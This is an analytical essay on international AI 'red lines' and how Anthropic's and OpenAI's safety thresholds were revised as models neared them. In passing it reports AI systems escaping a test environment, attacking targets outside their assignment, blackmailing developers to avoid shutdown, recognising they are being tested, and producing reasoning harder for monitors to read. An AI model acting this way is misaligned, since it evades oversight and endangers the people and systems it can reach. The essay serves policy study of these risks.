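The launch version of the list survives because an online critic copied it into a discussion with one of the organisers. It had eight examples. Four would prohibit uses of AI: authority over nuclear launches, killing by autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance or social scoring, and posing as a human. The other four concerned systems and would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them.

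By July 2026 the list had ten examples. One of the two additions would prohibit using AI that is more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations. The other would ban AI from generating images of child sexual abuse and from "hidden or manipulative interactions with minors". It also includes child-rights assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, which are sensible duties like those that apply to medicines, but not prohibitions.

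Five of the original eight examples fairly easily meet the test that a red line should address mass death or an irreversible loss of human control: nuclear launch, weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, self-replication and shutdown. All five remain on the widened list of ten, so their share has fallen from 63% to 50%.

The text of the call already mentioned manipulation of children before the 2026 addition, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published to accompany the launch, gives AI-generated child abuse material as its second example of a forbidden use. The wording of the addition closely follows the roundtable report from December 2025, including the phrase about hidden or manipulative interactions and the explanation that such harms are "cumulative". The workshops seem to have led the organisers to add an existing concern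 to the main list.

They did much less for loss of control. Only one of the eight original examples changed. The line on cyberattacks now lists three cases it must cover at a minimum, such as autonomous attacks from start to finish against well-defended infrastructure, which makes it longer but easier to test. The wording of the lines on self-replication and shutdown has not changed since the launch, even though nobody has settled what "significantly" improving means.

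Those two lines were already weaker than the scientists' version. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* lists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among those who called for red lines in Beijing, and all three signed the Global Call. The Beijing statement's five lines required both human approval and human assistance for self-improvement, while the Global Call's example requires only "explicit human authorization". It would therefore allow fully automated research if a laboratory had approved it. The organisers still cite the scientists' consensus as their source.

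Two other items from the Beijing list had been dropped by the time the Global Call launched. Power seeking has no counterpart on the new list, and deception has one in name only. The scientists in Beijing wanted to stop AI from misleading its designers and regulators about dangerous abilities, while the Global Call's example is about chatbots that pretend to be people. Copying a list into a new document gives the writers a chance to change every item, which simply adding an item does not.

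Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, does not appear among the examples either. When asked about this online, one of the organisers said the red line on self-improvement was meant to cover precursors to superintelligence, which makes the missing word "assistance" more important.

### What the workshops produced

The campaign says it held six workshops in five countries within six months of the launch, first in New York, then in London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. According to the FAQ, the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, systems that escape human control, large-scale manipulation, and harm to children.

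The convergence is less impressive than it sounds, because the organisers had published examples covering most of these domains before the workshops began. Still, the rule for choosing the six was fairly strict. An item had to come up in every workshop, and three of the launch examples did not: nuclear launch authority, mass surveillance and AI that poses as a human.

The London workshop was a closed session on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks should never be allowed. Staff transcribed and anonymised the discussions and sorted the results into seven domains. Five match the campaign's six red lines, with manipulation and children's safety combined into one. The campaign's list leaves out the other two,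 which are autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice.

The Future Society lists 18 possible red lines under these headings, with some repetition; a ban on covert signalling between AI systems appears three times. Four of the 18 concern human rights and justice, and only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants probably took these weapons more seriously than this count suggests, because several thought that existing treaties prohibited help with such weapons and that courts could extend those treaties to AI.

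Some of the proposals on loss of control are much more precise than anything in the FAQ. Participants discussed banning systems that update their own weights in real time, and denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on or to large financial and cloud services. An auditor could check all of these. But participants pointed out that AI already helps train and improve other AI, so any threshold for self-improvement would be arbitrary. They expected governments and companies to claim, in the name of national security, that superficial human oversight was enough. They also worried that a capable model could get around a ban on access to resources by persuading people to obtain them for it. The campaign had not added any of the three proposals to its list of examples by July 2026.

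The human rights lines differ in kind. One would stop AI from deciding criminal sentences or whether to separate children from their parents, which is a clear red line on how AI is used. Another, "mandatory contestability", would require that people have a real way to challenge AI decisions that affect their lives. This is a right to a procedure, and calling it a red line stretches the term. A third would reject certain justifications for collecting personal data, so it would forbid a legal argument more than a use of AI.

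The Future Society says that all 18 ideas had "notable support" but do not represent full consensus. Some participants feared that authoritarian governments would dilute the standards in UN talks on autonomous weapons, or that national lawmakers would add loopholes later. Those fears concern weaker wording, but the roundtable's results give more reason to worry about the length of the list.

### Geneva in July and September

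By the summer of 2026, human rights organisations that had not run the campaign were also using the term "red lines". On 8 July, during the week of the UN's Global Dialogue, 180 people met in Geneva at an event that the UN Human Rights Office helped to organise. About 70 came from civil society and 17 from industry. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that they debated how to put red lines into practice under international human rights law.

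Five civil society coalitions then wrote a joint account of the Global Dialogue, published as the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the official summary to call for "clear prohibitions or moratoria" on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. Their examples were biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative or deceptive design, AI that enables lethal force, targeting without meaningful human control, and AI that meaningfully enhances CBRN threats.

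These examples do not include loss of control. Elsewhere the coalitions say that the risk of harm rises as AI systems act more independently. They ask for "meaningful oversight", by which they mean that an accountable person should take part in decisions about people's lives and that the people affected should be able to get a remedy. A system could meet both requirements and still be impossible to shut down.

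The coalitions put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats last on their list, although this was the one item that could kill millions of people. Four weeks earlier, *Drawing the Line* (2026), the contribution of the digital-rights group Global Partners (GPD) to the same meeting, had given a shorter list that covered only rights violations and did not mention weapons.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, went further than either. In *HRC63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) said he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". He said that "AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers" to avoid being turned off is "too powerful". At a minimum, he wanted countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, with independent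 verification. *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief* (Raja, 2026) quotes his demand for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety.

Türk did not list the red lines he had in mind, but both of his examples are about loss of control and could happen without anyone intending harm. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the first with an incident in July, when one of OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In the same speech, Türk backed a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement and asked governments to consider AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment.

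A week later Türk wrote to governments and AI developers about "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). CeSIA and its partners say he has also asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement.

### The lists side by side

The table shows which items each list names. "Partly" means a list covers some of the item or includes it under a wider heading.

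| Item | Launch list, Sept 2025 | Athens Roundtable, Dec 2025 | Six workshop domains, 2026 | FAQ list, July 2026 | Civil society read-out, July 2026 | Türk, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear launch authority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, in a request to companies |
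| Escape from human control or shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI control of critical infrastructure | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Mass manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Children's safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mass surveillance or social scoring | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
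| AI posing as a human being | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Court decisions and the right to challenge AI | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Autonomous weapons are the only item in all six columns, though they are a borderline case of catastrophic risk. Among the plainly catastrophic items, weapons of mass destruction and escape from human control each appear in five. Nuclear launch authority and cyberattacks remain among the campaign's own examples but are not on the lists that rights organisations and officials drew up. Manipulation, children's safety and court decisions are the main additions.

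The text that all the signatories approved mentions mass unemployment, but none of the lists include it, presumably because nobody could say what developers would have to be forbidden to do. Asking for a specific prohibition therefore excludes some concerns, even popular ones, when the harm comes from many ordinary uses of AI at once.

### Is the label spreading or the concern?

The table may show that "red line" has become a popular label and is losing its original content as it spreads. If so, organisations that adopt the term would be likely to drop the catastrophic items, as the civil society coalitions did with loss of control. Treating contestability and child-rights assessments as red lines also fits this reading, because it extends the term beyond prohibitions to duties and procedures. Only one in six of the coalitions' examples is plainly catastrophic, compared with five in eight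 on the launch list.

The more hopeful reading is that long lists bring catastrophic risks to the attention of people who would otherwise have ignored them. If so, new allies should start to mention dangers outside their usual work, as the coalitions did with CBRN threats and Türk did with loss of control. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of the world's parliaments, worked with UN agencies to organise *Extreme risks from AI*, an event for legislators. The event cites the Global Call but names only four areas of concern, a list shorter and more focused on catastrophe than the campaign's own: cyberattacks, including risks to nuclear command; biological and chemical weapons; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control.

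Both readings seem partly right, but about different dangers. The red line on help with weapons is easy for people in different fields to support because it fits law that states already accept. A human rights lawyer can point to the chemical and biological weapons conventions without taking a view on how AI systems might behave. This red line also has an institution working on it. According to the FAQ, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, began listing ways to misuse AI in a report of March 2026.

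Loss of control has no such treaty. As precedents for red lines on self-replication and shutdown, the organisers cite only scientists and a set of guidelines from experts and civil society. For nuclear launch, by contrast, they cite an understanding between the United States and China, and for surveillance, a recommendation that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted.

Türk's speech is the best evidence that the concern can reach new people anyway, but it is weak evidence that lists of red lines spread it. He mentioned industry insiders and recent behaviour by AI systems, not the campaign. His office had helped to run the July convening, so he may well have picked up the phrase "red lines" from that work and the fear of losing control from the news. Without the incidents of 2026, he might have asked for red lines on surveillance.

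The table also can't show how much work each item received. The reworded cyber line is a small sign that people can still improve a catastrophic item when the list gets longer. But the two lines on loss of control suggest that a longer list may get in the way, since they went unchanged even though they come from the organisation with the strongest reason to improve them.

### How each list decides what belongs on it

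The FAQ defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". To test what this form of rule excludes, the critic who copied out the launch list invented three similar red lines, against AI that replaces many jobs, AI that says inaccurate things and AI that takes water from communities short of it. The critic thought all three were terrible policies but could not see what in the campaign's approach ruled them out. An organiser replied that the call names the risks it is about. But the call also names unemployment and disinformation, so this reply answers the water example better than the other two.

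None of the lists has a rule limiting entries to catastrophic AI risk. The Future Society comes closest, describing unacceptable uses of AI as those posing "large-scale, irreversible societal harms". A strict chair could have used that description to reject many of the 18 proposals, but participants put forward whatever they thought should never be permitted, and the authors recorded what gained support.

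The civil society coalitions have a more definite rule. They would prohibit uses that nobody can justify under human rights law as legally grounded, necessary or proportionate. Courts have long experience with this test, and it works well when a government wants to scan every face in a city. It works badly for a laboratory accident, because a company whose model escapes has not claimed that the escape was proportionate, and a judge therefore has no justification to reject. The coalitions did not ask for a case against reckless development, although a lawyer could build one on the protection that human rights law gives to life.

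Global Partners proposes a narrower test. It would draw red lines only around harms "inherent to a system's purpose", where no safeguard is enough, and not around harms that better design or oversight can reduce. A social scoring system would cross a red line because its purpose is to score people, but a general-purpose chatbot that could help somebody make a virus would not, because helping with viruses is not its purpose and its developer can add safeguards. Taken literally, the test leaves out most of the capability lines in the scientists' and developers' documents, including every threshold that applies "unless adequately mitigated".

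Some criteria for choosing red lines favour dangers that are easy to define. Six months before the Global Call, the World Economic Forum (2025) published three desirable properties for red lines: clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. A ban on AI images of child abuse has all three. Most people would accept a ban on power-seeking AI in principle, but it lacks clarity because no one has found a good way to measure an undue gain in power. A drafter who applied these properties strictly would keep the first ban and postpone the second, even if power-seeking AI were much more dangerous.

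Who took part seems to have mattered more than any written rule. Loss of control came up at all six workshops run by organisations that worry about it, but it was not on the list that five rights coalitions wrote together. A campaign that wants other groups to keep loss of control on their lists may therefore achieve more by sending someone to their drafting meetings than by improving its own definition.

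The Global Call's organisers have since changed how they choose their demands. In their September 2026 statement with AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society still mention manipulation, children and human rights, but they give priority to limiting recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. They argue that every other danger takes time to address and that self-improving AI would leave institutions even further behind. This gives a children's charity or a privacy group a reason to support a limit on AI research even if it doesn't believe AI could cause human extinction. They also propose turning the limits that companies already set for themselves into a common threshold with independent verification.

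Twenty-two organisations had signed the statement after four days, including Youth for Privacy and the Future of Life Institute. The Global Call had 70 on its first day. The organisers may have spent longer recruiting for the launch, so the gap doesn't prove that a narrower demand attracts less support. But many of the 22 already work on AI safety, and most of the rights and children's groups that signed the broad call in 2025 and 2026 had not yet signed the narrow statement.

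## What happened to developers' thresholds as models approached them

Governments have not yet agreed on a red line for frontier AI, so there is no record of what happens to one when a model reaches it. AI companies have had thresholds in force since 2023, and their models have been reaching some of them since 2025.

A company could weaken its framework by adding so many risks that the catastrophic ones get less attention, or by relaxing what it must do when a model crosses a threshold. Companies have mostly kept their lists of risks short, but they have more often relaxed their promises to stop.

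### Which risks the companies added and dropped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set thresholds for four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, autonomous models and persuasion. A model would reach the top level for persuasion, Critical, if it could talk "almost anyone" into acting against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

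According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk belongs on the list if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria and removed it. The Global Call has no rule this definite for admitting risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive", accepting that society must deal with much of the problem but not that this excuses the company. The objection has some force, because a system that could convince almost anyone of anything could probably convince the people guarding it.

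OpenAI has since returned to harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet specific legal obligations. The framework also covers loss of control, cyberattacks and CBRN risks.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by expanding its framework. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended coverage to models that might resist correction or shutdown (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", in some areas.

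Anthropic added and removed risks in version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, list the changes in their assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic added "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates the training or use of its successors. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. It did not explain the removals, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may no longer have thought these risks likely to cause a catastrophe.

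The additions at Google DeepMind and Anthropic all plausibly concern catastrophic risk. Neither company added job losses, discrimination or children's safety to its thresholds. Developers can address such problems in other documents. For example, OpenAI's safety report on its Astra model has a section on teenage users, but OpenAI did not set a threshold on that subject that would require it to stop. Being able to address other concerns elsewhere may have done as much to keep the lists of thresholds short as any rule about what belongs on them.

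### Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), or pause. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about the models that would need them.

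The commitment had an exception from the start. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, it could do so if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that many people still believed the pause was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

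Other changes were smaller. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) reported in October 2024 that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that, in one area, it had not designed its tests to establish a safety margin mentioned in the policy. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The lapses were trivial, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic had set itself a numerical target and admitted missing it.

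In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already exempted Anthropic from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic widened this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, and described the change as a minor revision. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month, so it had narrowed the requirement just before having to meet it.

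By early 2026 Anthropic's models were also close to its threshold for automated AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold in version 3.0.

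The same rewrite removed Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, with an exception if rivals lag behind | No commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons | In force | Still in force, whatever rivals do |
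| Protecting models from theft by states | Required at a higher level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | Replacing an entry-level researcher | Compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| Duty at that threshold | Make a case that the risks are acceptably low | Pursue the relevant goals in a published safety roadmap |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models in internal use |

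Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard but changed the starting point for future ones. Previously, it started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's old and new policies both allow it to go ahead with weak safeguards if no rival adopts strong ones. Under the old policy, the company had to invoke an exception to do this, and it had promised to argue for government regulation when it did. The new policy requires no exception, so it removes an occasion on which outsiders would have noticed the standard falling, and giving them that notice is much of the purpose of a fixed line.

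Anthropic revised the policy three more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. In May, with version 3.3, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of these revisions restored the commitment to pause.

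### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

The first problem Anthropic cited was ambiguous test results. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to show other companies and governments. Instead, its models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the result was ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

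Anthropic's next reason was that its rivals would not stop. If it paused alone, it argued, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. It had expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but federal policy in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Finally, Anthropic argued that no single company could build some of the safeguards it might need. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft. The highest security level in the report is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND says this level is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community.

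These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Ambiguous tests are a reason to add safeguards before the evidence is conclusive, as Anthropic did in 2025, but a weaker reason to remove the consequence of crossing a threshold. It is even stranger to drop a promise to pause because adequate safeguards may be impossible, since the promise matters most when nobody knows how to make a model safe. The companies at Seoul, including Anthropic, had said they would not develop or deploy a model at all in that case. The case for removing the consequence depends mostly on the argument about rivals, which holds only if a careful company at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its own models add to it.

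### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says its biggest change is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He says conditional commitments were meant to build agreement that could turn into regulation, but that sufficient regulation now looks unlikely. He also thinks the old policy gave Anthropic bad incentives, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause.

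Critics reply that the link between a threshold and a pause was the whole point of the policy, and that a promise a company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment. They expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the requirement to pause. Some say the company's staff had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it.

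The critics are right about what Anthropic let people believe, though the exception in the footnote weakens their reading of the text. However, Anthropic removed the commitment instead of using that exception, which would have required it to identify a rival that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They compare three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have left it behind its competitors. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third choice because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

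They still see a real loss, because pausing is expensive and so would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Reporting that the risk is unacceptably high and then justifying the model's release anyway won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return. Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If collective action is the real problem, they add, the company ought to campaign harder for regulation.

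These cases support the premise that people notice when somebody removes a specific limit. Hardly anyone complained publicly when the Seoul ministers' promise of thresholds lapsed. Critics did object when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, because it had been in a published policy for more than two years, but their objections did not bring it back.

### OpenAI's Astra and the Critical threshold

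In its April 2025 update, OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Company leaders could also reject the recommendations of OpenAI's internal safety advisers.

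At the time, the top threshold for cyberattacks seemed remote. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls it "extremely high". A model would reach it if it could either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

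Sixteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Shortly before the announcement, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI then paused aspects of development over safety for the first time.

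OpenAI paused several things, for different reasons. The table draws on OpenAI's announcements and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and scoring its attempts.

| What OpenAI paused | What prompted it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Piece by piece, under new controls |
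| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The finding of 7 August | As each piece of work met the rules; many were still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The incident, the finding about Astra and rapid progress in research | 28 August |

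The third row is the only one that OpenAI's threshold alone clearly explains. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to allow time to strengthen the training systems. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

According to Fortune, the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra throughout. A strict reader could call this a partial breach, but OpenAI could answer that a pause is meant to make time for safeguards and that the work it continued already had them. OpenAI could not have made this argument under the scientists' Beijing line on cyberattacks.

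OpenAI put substantial safeguards in place. It isolated research systems from the internet and from each other, encrypted copies of the model, and extended its automatic monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

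On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in a browser component. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, it took control of a computer through a file opened in the browser.

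OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after it first raised the alarm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI set tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work, giving access first to a small group of testers and planning to extend it through a programme for defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

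Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. This is a big improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

For the predecessor it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has separate filters and can restrict suspicious accounts. So whether the remaining risk was low enough depended on how well all the layers worked together, and OpenAI judged this itself.

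Outside testers gave mixed evidence. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated cybersecurity challenges, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Apollo Research, which had three days for its tests, found that Astra's reasoning often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo therefore does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

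OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because its written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour. The company promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are safe, but it does not state the limit. The limit could become an important red line if OpenAI specifies it.

On 18 August, eleven days after the finding about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It wanted the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework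 to codify this, so Astra had already been released under the old rules.

The planned changes look stricter in at least this respect. But a company that rewrites a threshold just as its models reach it invites suspicion. The Financial Times added to that suspicion by claiming that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

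On the available evidence, OpenAI's threshold led the company to stop some work, pay for expensive monitoring and restrict a valuable product. The threshold did not keep a model with Critical capabilities off the market, and OpenAI had never promised that it would.

### What researchers think of a line on automated research

Anthropic's trouble with its threshold for AI research raises the question of whether AI researchers want a red line at all. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

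Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Even so, they were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

The sample can't show what the whole field thinks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through personal connections and recommendations. The interviewers also defined a red line loosely, as a limit whose crossing should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, so someone who supports red lines might still oppose a ban. The interviews took place before Anthropic dropped its pause and before Astra, so opinions may have changed since.

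The preference for transparency makes sense because 17 of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use. If that happens, nobody outside would know that a system had crossed a red line unless the developer had to report it. Anthropic's Risk Reports provide some of this reporting by covering some internal models, but Anthropic decides which of those models are risky enough to include.

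Field and colleagues also give a small example of how a written red line can drift. They quote the Beijing line on self-improvement as requiring human approval but leave out its requirement of human assistance, which the Global Call's example also omits.

### What rigidity costs

Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for models that did not yet exist. In 2023, when its models were essentially chatbots, Anthropic could describe the safeguards for the next generation fairly well, but it had to guess the requirements for later generations or leave them blank. When the time came to fill them in, the strongest security it had in mind was more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. A developer that sets thresholds early can therefore end up having to choose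 between keeping a requirement it cannot meet, adopting one that demands little, and publicly backing down.

Waiting to plan safeguards is also risky. OpenAI had 27 days between suspecting that Astra was Critical and releasing it. If it had only started thinking about safeguards in that period, it would have had commercial reasons to settle for whatever it could build quickly. Its framework had at least already required safeguards during development as well as before release.

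A red line can also be in the wrong place. The most serious event in the OpenAI episode was the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model that OpenAI had not rated Critical. Astra was the first to receive that rating. The threshold measured how well a model could attack hardened targets, but the danger came from a less capable model in a poorly contained test. Anthropic's choice of risks had a similar gap. The company removed cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, and by August, according to Axios, it had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations.

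Anthropic's new threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to define a threshold unambiguously. The company first described a model that could "compress" two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress.

The difference could be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the speed of progress depends equally on research labour L and computing power K:

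speed = √(L × K).

A model that makes researchers twice as productive doubles L, which multiplies the speed by √2, an increase of about 41%. It would have to make researchers four times as productive to double the speed with the same computers. A model could therefore transform a laboratory's work and remain well below the threshold.

The clarified version is closer to the danger people fear, progress too fast for anyone to oversee, but it is harder to test in time. Evaluators can test a model on a junior researcher's tasks within days. They might need months to see that the whole field has sped up, and by then the model may have helped build its successor.

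A threshold with a costly consequence also gives a company a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed, D the cost to the company of declaring a crossing, and H the loss it would suffer from staying silent if the model had in fact crossed. A company that cares only about its own costs will declare when

p × H > D, or p > D / H.

Suppose a company puts the harm from failing to declare a real threshold crossing at $10 billion. If declaring means adding safeguards for $1 billion, the company will declare once it thinks a crossing is at least 10% likely. If declaring means a pause that costs $8 billion, it will wait until it is 80% sure. The numbers are invented, but they show why a harsher consequence can make a threshold less sensitive. Ambiguous tests make this worse, because a company can keep its estimate at 60% for a long time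 without anyone being able to prove it wrong.

The cases fit this reasoning loosely. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without being sure they were necessary, and later described their cost as reasonable. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could not rule out a crossing, and its framework let it release the model once the safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold with more demanding requirements. The case was unclear and Anthropic had a stake in it, but the decision doesn't show bad faith, since the company still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, which was much of what a crossing would have required. An independent evaluator would not bear the cost D and could declare a crossing on weaker evidence. It would need access to the model and enough time, though, and Apollo had only three days with Astra.

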